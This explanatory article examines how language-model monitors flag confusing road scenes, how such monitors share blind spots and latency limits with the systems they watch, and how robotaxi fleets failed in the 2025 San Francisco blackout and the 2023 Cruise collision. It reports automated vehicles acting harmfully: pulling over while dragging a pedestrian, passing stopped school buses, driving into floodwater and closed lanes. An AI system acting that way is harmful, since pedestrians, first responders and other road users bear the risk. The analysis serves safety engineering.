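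Models fail less often on everyday questions than on this exam, because Kelly and colleagues accepted only questions that at least one of a panel of models got wrong. People working alone without tools answered 91% of the original questions correctly, but nobody tested them on the variants.

Most of the remaining errors concern vision. Misreading an image caused 73% of wrong answers, and the most common mistake was to misjudge a position, direction or path. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high improved its consistency score by 42 percentage points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but by only 3 on vision. This matters for a model that monitors the road, because the meaning of a traffic light can depend on whether the light is standing beside a truck or lying on top of one.

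### Familiar objects in a misleading arrangement

A Tesla once followed a truck carrying traffic lights, and its display showed a stream of lights passing through the car. The car had correctly recognised real traffic lights, but they were cargo. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) calls such a scene a *semantic anomaly*, where each object is familiar but the combination misleads the system as a whole. Another example is a stop sign pictured on a billboard. In these novel combinations, the relation between the parts changes what the system should do.

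Elhafsi and colleagues built a monitor and tested it in CARLA, a driving simulator. Twice a second, it works as follows:

1. An object detector lists what the camera sees, with short descriptions such as "near the road".
2. A program inserts the list into a prompt that asks whether anything in the scene could confuse a driverless car.
3. A language model, text-davinci-003, reasons through the objects in writing and classifies the scene as normal or anomalous.

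The monitor flagged 92% of 50 anomalies, including 84% of the trucks with traffic lights. A Mahalanobis detector flagged 48%, and a detector based on the perception network's uncertainty flagged 30%.

It also raised false alarms on 22% of ordinary observations, or about 26 a minute. The rate was highest for ordinary traffic lights, at 46% on routes without anomalies. Many of the false alarms came from the object detector, which sometimes reported billboards that weren't there. With perfect descriptions, the monitor caught every anomaly and its false-alarm rate fell to 8%.

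The scoring method inflates the detection rates. Elhafsi and colleagues counted an anomaly as detected if the monitor flagged it at any moment while it was visible, but they counted false alarms per observation. A monitor that flagged 22% of observations at random would have a 92% chance of flagging an anomaly visible for five seconds. But the Mahalanobis detector was scored the same way and had a similar false-alarm rate (21%), so the language model's lead over it is probably real.

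The language model was no use for catching the car's perception errors. When the car's object detector misidentified an object or drew its outline wrongly, the monitor raised an alarm only 9% of the time, compared with 42% when the detector was right. The uncertainty-based detector caught 80% of those errors, with a false-alarm rate of 46%. A car would need both kinds of monitor to detect perception errors as well as scenes that don't make sense.

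Spotting confusing objects is also not enough to predict every failure. In a second experiment, a robot arm had to put coloured blocks into bowls while an extra object lay on the table. The language model flagged 86% of the objects chosen to resemble the blocks or bowls, such as a spatula with a square purple head, and 16% of the others. But the arm failed about 30% of the time even with no extra object present, often by reaching for empty parts of the table, and a description of the scene would not have predicted those failures.

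### A fast check and a slow one

A language model that writes out its reasoning can be too slow to avoid a danger. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) therefore divides the work between two models. A small language model turns a description of the current scene into a list of numbers, which the system compares with stored lists from past trips, much as a nearest-neighbour detector does. If the scene is unlike anything stored, a large model decides whether the difference matters. While the large model reasons, the controller follows a path that keeps every available fallback possible, usually by slowing down.

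In the CARLA scenes, the fast check did as well as the large models or better. The rows for text use correct descriptions of the objects:

| Monitor | Anomalies flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 40% | 13% |
| GPT-4V, with written reasoning | 89% | 10% |
| Comparison of texts, small model (MPNet) | 69% | 5% |
| Comparison of texts, larger model (Mistral) | 95% | 5% |
| Comparison of images (CLIP) | 86% | 5% |
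| Comparison of images (CLIP), new routes | 99% | 57% |

The image version was fragile, as the last row shows. CLIP handles new pairs of objects in photographs well, but here it reacted to anything that looked different. When the stored trips came only from other routes, it flagged more than half of the ordinary scenes on the test routes. Comparing text avoids this problem because a description leaves out what the buildings look like. MPNet also became less accurate as the number of objects in the scene rose, which matters for compound events, while Mistral's accuracy stayed steady.

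The delays vary by a factor of several hundred. On a computer small enough for a drone, MPNet took 0.03 seconds and Mistral took 0.3. Querying GPT-3.5 over the internet took 3.1 seconds on average, and GPT-4 took 18.9. A car at 50 km/h would travel about 4 metres before Mistral finished, 43 metres before GPT-3.5 did and 260 metres before GPT-4 did. Newer models and chips will have changed these figures, but a model that writes out its reasoning will still be slower than a single numerical comparison.

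Sinha and colleagues prove that the robot will reach the fallback the large model chooses, as long as the model answers within a set time. In 500 simulated drone flights with a limit of 1.5 seconds, the drone always reached the fallback, compared with 23% of the time for a planner that ignored the delay. GPT-3.5's actual response time averaged twice that limit, so a drone that relied on it would need plans that keep the fallbacks reachable for longer.

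The proof doesn't cover whether the choice is right. In written scenes about an air taxi, GPT-4 intervened for 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones. If both stages performed this well on the road and made their errors independently, together they would catch about 85% of dangerous anomalies and wrongly intervene in 0.5% of ordinary observations. At two observations a second, that is 36 wrong interventions an hour, although many would come from the same few scenes. The fast check alone would also make the car hesitate about six times a minute.

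### When the model gives the robot its plan

Developers now also use vision-language models to turn spoken or written instructions into a robot's actions, so the model that plans the actions has to detect the problem itself. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tests such models on 6,069 instructions that a robot shouldn't carry out, each based on a real photograph. Some fail only because of how familiar things combine. For example, a keyboard and a cup are both ordinary, but the keyboard won't fit inside the cup.

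Gemini 2.5 Flash did best but declined only 39% of the instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model made for robots, declined 16.5%. Better prompting raised the robotics model's figure to 93.6%, so it could recognise most of the problems when the prompt led it to check for them. However, every instruction in the set called for refusal, so a planner that refused everything would score 100%. The test therefore doesn't measure how many sensible instructions the prompted model would also refuse.

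### Does the monitor share the blind spots?

The strongest reason to use a language model as a monitor is that its knowledge comes from a different source. The car at the crossroads had no training images showing that an officer overrides the usual response to unlit traffic lights, but traffic codes state this rule in words. A monitor that receives the description "police officer with a raised palm, traffic lights unlit" has the information it needs to apply that rule. If the object detector reports a pedestrian instead of an officer, the monitor has no basis for flagging a problem.

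A monitor helps only if it catches the scenes that the car gets wrong. Suppose a car mishandles 100 of 1,000 odd scenes, and the monitor misses 80 of the 1,000, for a detection rate of 92%. Those 80 misses could include eight of the car's failures or 50 of them, so a developer has to measure the monitor's detection rate on those failures.

Elhafsi and colleagues in effect did this, because every anomaly in their driving test made the simulated car stop somewhere dangerous. But that car followed hand-written rules and had no general knowledge, so its mistakes were unlike a language model's. A car that plans with a vision-language model would have more in common with its monitor.

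Buying the monitor from another company may not help much, since language models from different developers make many of the same mistakes. In one group of spatial questions in Humanity's First Exam, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Together, the models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic got that variant wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, but got the other three questions in the group wrong in only 11 of 324.

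## What happens when a driverless car stops or asks for help in a rare event?

A driverless car that flags an unfamiliar scene usually stops, pulls over or asks a person for help. These fallbacks can work for one car with one fault but fail in a compound event. In San Francisco in 2025, a blackout left cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, blocking streets while they waited for remote workers. In the same city in 2023, a car from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, hit a pedestrian and dragged her as it tried to pull over.

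### The blackout of 20 December 2025

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city. Many traffic lights went dark, and police directed traffic by hand at some junctions, much as in the crossroads example. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and they wait for the answer.

Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission this sequence:

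- At about noon, the first signals went dark. For several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them.
- At about 3 p.m., Waymo's own facilities lost power, and it began calling cars back to the depot.
- At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above normal and replies slowed down.
- At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its ride service. It resumed the next day in most areas.

*Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post Waymo wrote days later, reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Even if all of them had been at dark signals, more than three-quarters of the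 crossings would have involved no long stop, so dark signals alone were not the problem. But that average covers the whole day, including the early hours when the help desk was keeping up.

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says in its summary of a March 2026 hearing that stalled Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout. The summary also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but Waymo's figure is the number of stops, not cars. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that one caller spent 53 minutes on hold.

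Failing mobile networks may have made the delays worse, but there is little evidence for this. Lawler, in *Frozen Waymos backed up San Francisco traffic during a widespread power outage*, mentions limited wireless data. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, speculates that a complete loss of connection would have cut the cars off from remote help. In its filing, Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests and doesn't mention the network. Remote workers kept answering, though slowly, so a complete loss is unlikely, but weak coverage could have delayed some replies.

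### How a help desk fails all at once

Suppose a hypothetical fleet has 600 cars, each moving car asks for help about once an hour, and an operator needs one minute per request. About ten requests arrive each minute, keeping an average of ten operators busy. If the requests are independent, the number of busy operators typically varies by only about three (the square root of ten). With 20 operators, only about one request in 270 has to wait.

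Then the power fails, and each moving car asks once every 12 minutes. The 600 cars would make 50 requests a minute, but 20 operators can answer only 20. The backlog stops growing once so many cars are waiting that the rest make just 20 requests a minute:

moving cars / 12 = 20, so moving cars = 240

The other 360 cars are standing still. Operators are helping 20 of them, and the remaining 340 wait about 340 / 20 = 17 minutes each. More than half the fleet would be stationary within half an hour. The table also shows what happens with more operators or slower answers:

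| Conditions | Operators | Time per request | Cars standing still | Wait for an operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 20 | 1 minute | 10 | Almost none |
| Blackout | 20 | 1 minute | 360 | 17 minutes |
| Blackout | 40 | 1 minute | 120 | 2 minutes |
| Blackout, harder scenes | 20 | 2 minutes | 480 | 46 minutes |

Figures from ordinary operation don't show that such a surge in requests can happen. Because the requests share a cause, multiplying their separate probabilities would make the surge look practically impossible. A larger fleet doesn't help either, because requests with a common cause grow in proportion to the fleet instead of averaging out more smoothly, as independent requests would.

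The example can't be matched to what happened on the real evening. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, but the company declined to tell the hearing the ratio of operators to cars. The real queue may also have been less orderly than the one in the example. Smith points out that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than the shortage of operators alone. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so answering a car at the back of a line would not have helped until the car at the front moved.

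### What Waymo and the regulators changed

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment and is now adapting them to its current scale. It has added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, so the cars have more context and send fewer requests.

This makes use of the correlation that caused the trouble, since one answer can serve hundreds of requests that have the same cause. In the example above, cutting requests to one an hour per car would clear the backlog without extra operators. But a wrong answer would also reach hundreds of cars at once, and a car informed that a district has no power would still have to determine whether an officer is standing at the next junction.

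Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars in November 2026 because they had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The company was still working on a remedy at the end of the month. Officers commonly direct traffic during power cuts, as Hogan notes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. Neither report links the fault to the blackout updates, and the cars may have had it before then.

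The regulators first had to find out what had happened. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a conference in January 2026, Waymo cited trade secrets and refused to say how many cars had stalled. Waymo disclosed the number of stops three weeks later.

In April, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules, described in its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and police can cite a company for its cars' traffic violations. Local officials can order driverless cars out of an emergency area. The cars then have two minutes to leave, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital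 Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

The blackout was only one reason for these rules. At the March hearing, a city supervisor was already contrasting the 30 seconds that state law requires with the long waits in December. Answering fire crews faster doesn't shorten the queue of cars waiting for help, although an order to clear an area could keep cars from blocking it.

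### The Cruise collision

The other failure involved a single car and took less than nine seconds. On the night of 2 October 2023, a pedestrian was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. A human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. Cruise (2024) published an investigation that it had commissioned, including a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent reconstructed the events from the car's recorded data:

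| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event | What the software registered |
|---|---|---|
| −4.8 | The Nissan approaches the pedestrian | Predicted paths that could meet, but the planner didn't consider a collision between them |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph | No expectation that either would enter the car's lane |
| −0.78 | She lands in front of the Cruise car | Intermittent tracking of her position |
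| −0.25 | The car begins to brake and steer | Something occupying the space ahead |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph | A collision on the car's side |
| 1.78 | The car stops for less than a tenth of a second | An unacceptable place to stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her | A pullover in progress |
| 5.8 | Her body is resisting the wheels | A mismatch in wheel speeds |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest after about 20 feet | A degraded state |

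The software located the impact from the last tracked positions of objects around the car. Just before the collision, the lidar sensors supplying those positions detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact. After a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop, but the software rated the side impact as less severe and directed the car to pull over to the outermost lane.

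The car was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge wrong, so the software rejected the position and the car kept moving. The car would probably have stayed still if either the impact location or the map had been correct.

Cruise's software got the pedestrian's location wrong. Recognising her as a person would not have been enough, because after a collision the software already treated every object other than a motor vehicle as a possible person. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed.

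In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) draws harsher conclusions from the same evidence. Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the collision. Koopman points out that the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, and that braking when she landed in front of it would have prevented the impact. He also recommends assuming that both parts of the investigation present Cruise as favourably as possible.

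Exponent and Koopman agree about what happened next. Exponent writes that an alert driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on. Remote workers connected to the car within five seconds, when it was already dragging the pedestrian. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for them. Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, they had a defect that could make a car pull over when it should have stayed still, for example after hitting a pedestrian lying low in its path.

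### A stopped car is not always a safe one

The Cruise car pulled over to reach a *minimal risk condition*. SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, uses this term for a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman notes that the risk doesn't have to be minimal in any objective sense. Leaving the traffic lane makes another vehicle less likely to hit the stopped car, but the benefit depends on nobody being under the car when it moves. In the blackout, staying put reduced the risk of driving into cross traffic but endangered people waiting for an ambulance.

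Smith wants the definition to include a minimum standard. He also argues that the way a car waits for help affects its level of automation. A Level 4 car can reach a minimal risk condition without a person, whereas a Level 3 car relies on someone to take over. If a car simply pauses in a busy lane where a human driver wouldn't, Smith thinks it is arguably Level 3.

Many safety checks look for parts that have broken. ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers dangers that arise when everything works as designed, under the name *safety of the intended functionality*. Its hazard analysis goes roughly as follows:

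1. Identify a dangerous behaviour, such as moving with a person under the car.
2. Look for weaknesses in the design that could cause it, called *functional insufficiencies*. Here, one was a method of locating impacts that relied on sensors with a poor view of the area near the bumper.
3. Look for *triggering conditions* that would expose the weakness, such as a person lying low in front of the car.
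4. Change the design or restrict where the car operates, then test the known dangerous scenarios and search for unknown ones.

The unknown scenarios are the hardest part because no list of conditions covers every combination. Koopman reports that Cruise staff called the demand to track a pedestrian through such a crash an "insane hypothetical". But engineers who start from the dangerous behaviour don't have to predict how a person would end up under the car. They could require a car that hits anything that might be a person to stay still until someone has checked. This rule would cover both a pedestrian thrown by a Nissan and a cyclist who had slipped on ice.

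### Handing over to a simpler controller

Engineers can also pair a complex driving system with a simpler backup whose behaviour they can verify. A monitor switches to the backup while it can still keep the car safe. Suppose the backup only brakes in a straight line. At 50 km/h (13.9 metres a second), with a delay of half a second and braking at 6 metres per second squared, it needs

13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² / (2 × 6) ≈ 23 metres

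If the monitor always switches before the clear road ahead falls below 23 metres, engineers can prove that the car will stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle. The proof assumes that the braking works and the measured distance is right. It doesn't cover whether the car should stay where it stops.

Cruise had a backup of this kind. Its safety documentation ranked malfunctions by how much driving ability remained. After a partial loss of the main system, a secondary system would slow the car gradually and steer it away from places such as junctions. After a total loss, the car would stop quickly in its lane.

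On 2 October the main system hadn't malfunctioned, so it stayed in control and began to pull over. The car stopped only when the pedestrian's body caused a mismatch in wheel speeds, which the software treated as a fault. Otherwise, it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. To help in such a case, the monitor would have to respond to dangerous situations as well as broken parts, for example by blocking all movement after a collision.

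### The flood that the car detected

A driverless car can detect a danger and still drive into it, as one did in April 2026. Waymo's report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), describes an empty car that came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. The Washington Times (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio and that the flood swept the car away, injuring no one. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

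While it worked on a permanent remedy, Waymo reduced the cars' *operational design domain*, which typically specifies roads, speeds, places and weather. It used weather-based controls and map changes to keep cars off faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This makes the cars less dependent on assessing floodwater correctly when they reach it, but it also stops service on many roads that turn out to be dry.

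The same approach ended Waymo's freeway trips in November. Its cars had entered closed freeway lanes 11 times since the start of October. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that three of those incidents came days after an update meant to reduce the problem. California then banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo withdrew from freeways nationwide.

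A company can exclude freeways because it knows where they are, but it can't mark in advance every junction where an officer will step into the road. That may be one reason why the recall over hand signals had no immediate remedy. The limits on when a car may drive also have to cover the availability of remote help. Dark traffic signals were among the conditions Waymo intended its cars to handle, but during the blackout its help desk could not handle so many requests at once. A company could let its cars drive only while operators answer promptly, and start taking cars off the road as soon as the waiting time rises.

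### Asking too often or acting alone

If a car asks for help less often, it has to act alone more often, which shifts the harm to different people. A car waiting for help delays the drivers behind it and may delay an ambulance on its way to a patient. The head of San Francisco's emergency department told the March hearing that city crews had become "a default roadside assistance" for the cars. When a car wrongly acts alone, the people around it, such as pedestrians and construction workers, are most at risk.

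Pressure to reduce one problem can make another worse. Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded cars blocking traffic may have led Cruise to have its cars pull over so quickly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns Waymo cars that stopped for school buses and then drove on while the buses' red lights were still flashing. It notes that Waymo had designed the cars to avoid holding up buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says that cars entered freeway construction zones partly because they put too much weight on avoiding other hazards.

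A queue also changes when the car should ask for help. In the crossroads example, the penalty was 50 for an error and 5 for asking, so under Chow's rule the car should ask whenever its confidence was below 90%. Suppose every minute of waiting adds 1 to the penalty for asking. With a 17-minute queue, that penalty rises to 22, and the threshold falls to 1 − 22/50 = 56%. During a blackout, when its confidence is least reliable, the car that was 72% confident in the wrong answer would now drive past the officer's raised palm instead of asking for help.

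More operators would keep the threshold high, but the company would have to pay them, and the queue mostly harms other people. In the invented blackout, employing 20 operators instead of 40 saves the company 20 salaries but leaves 240 more cars stopped in the streets.
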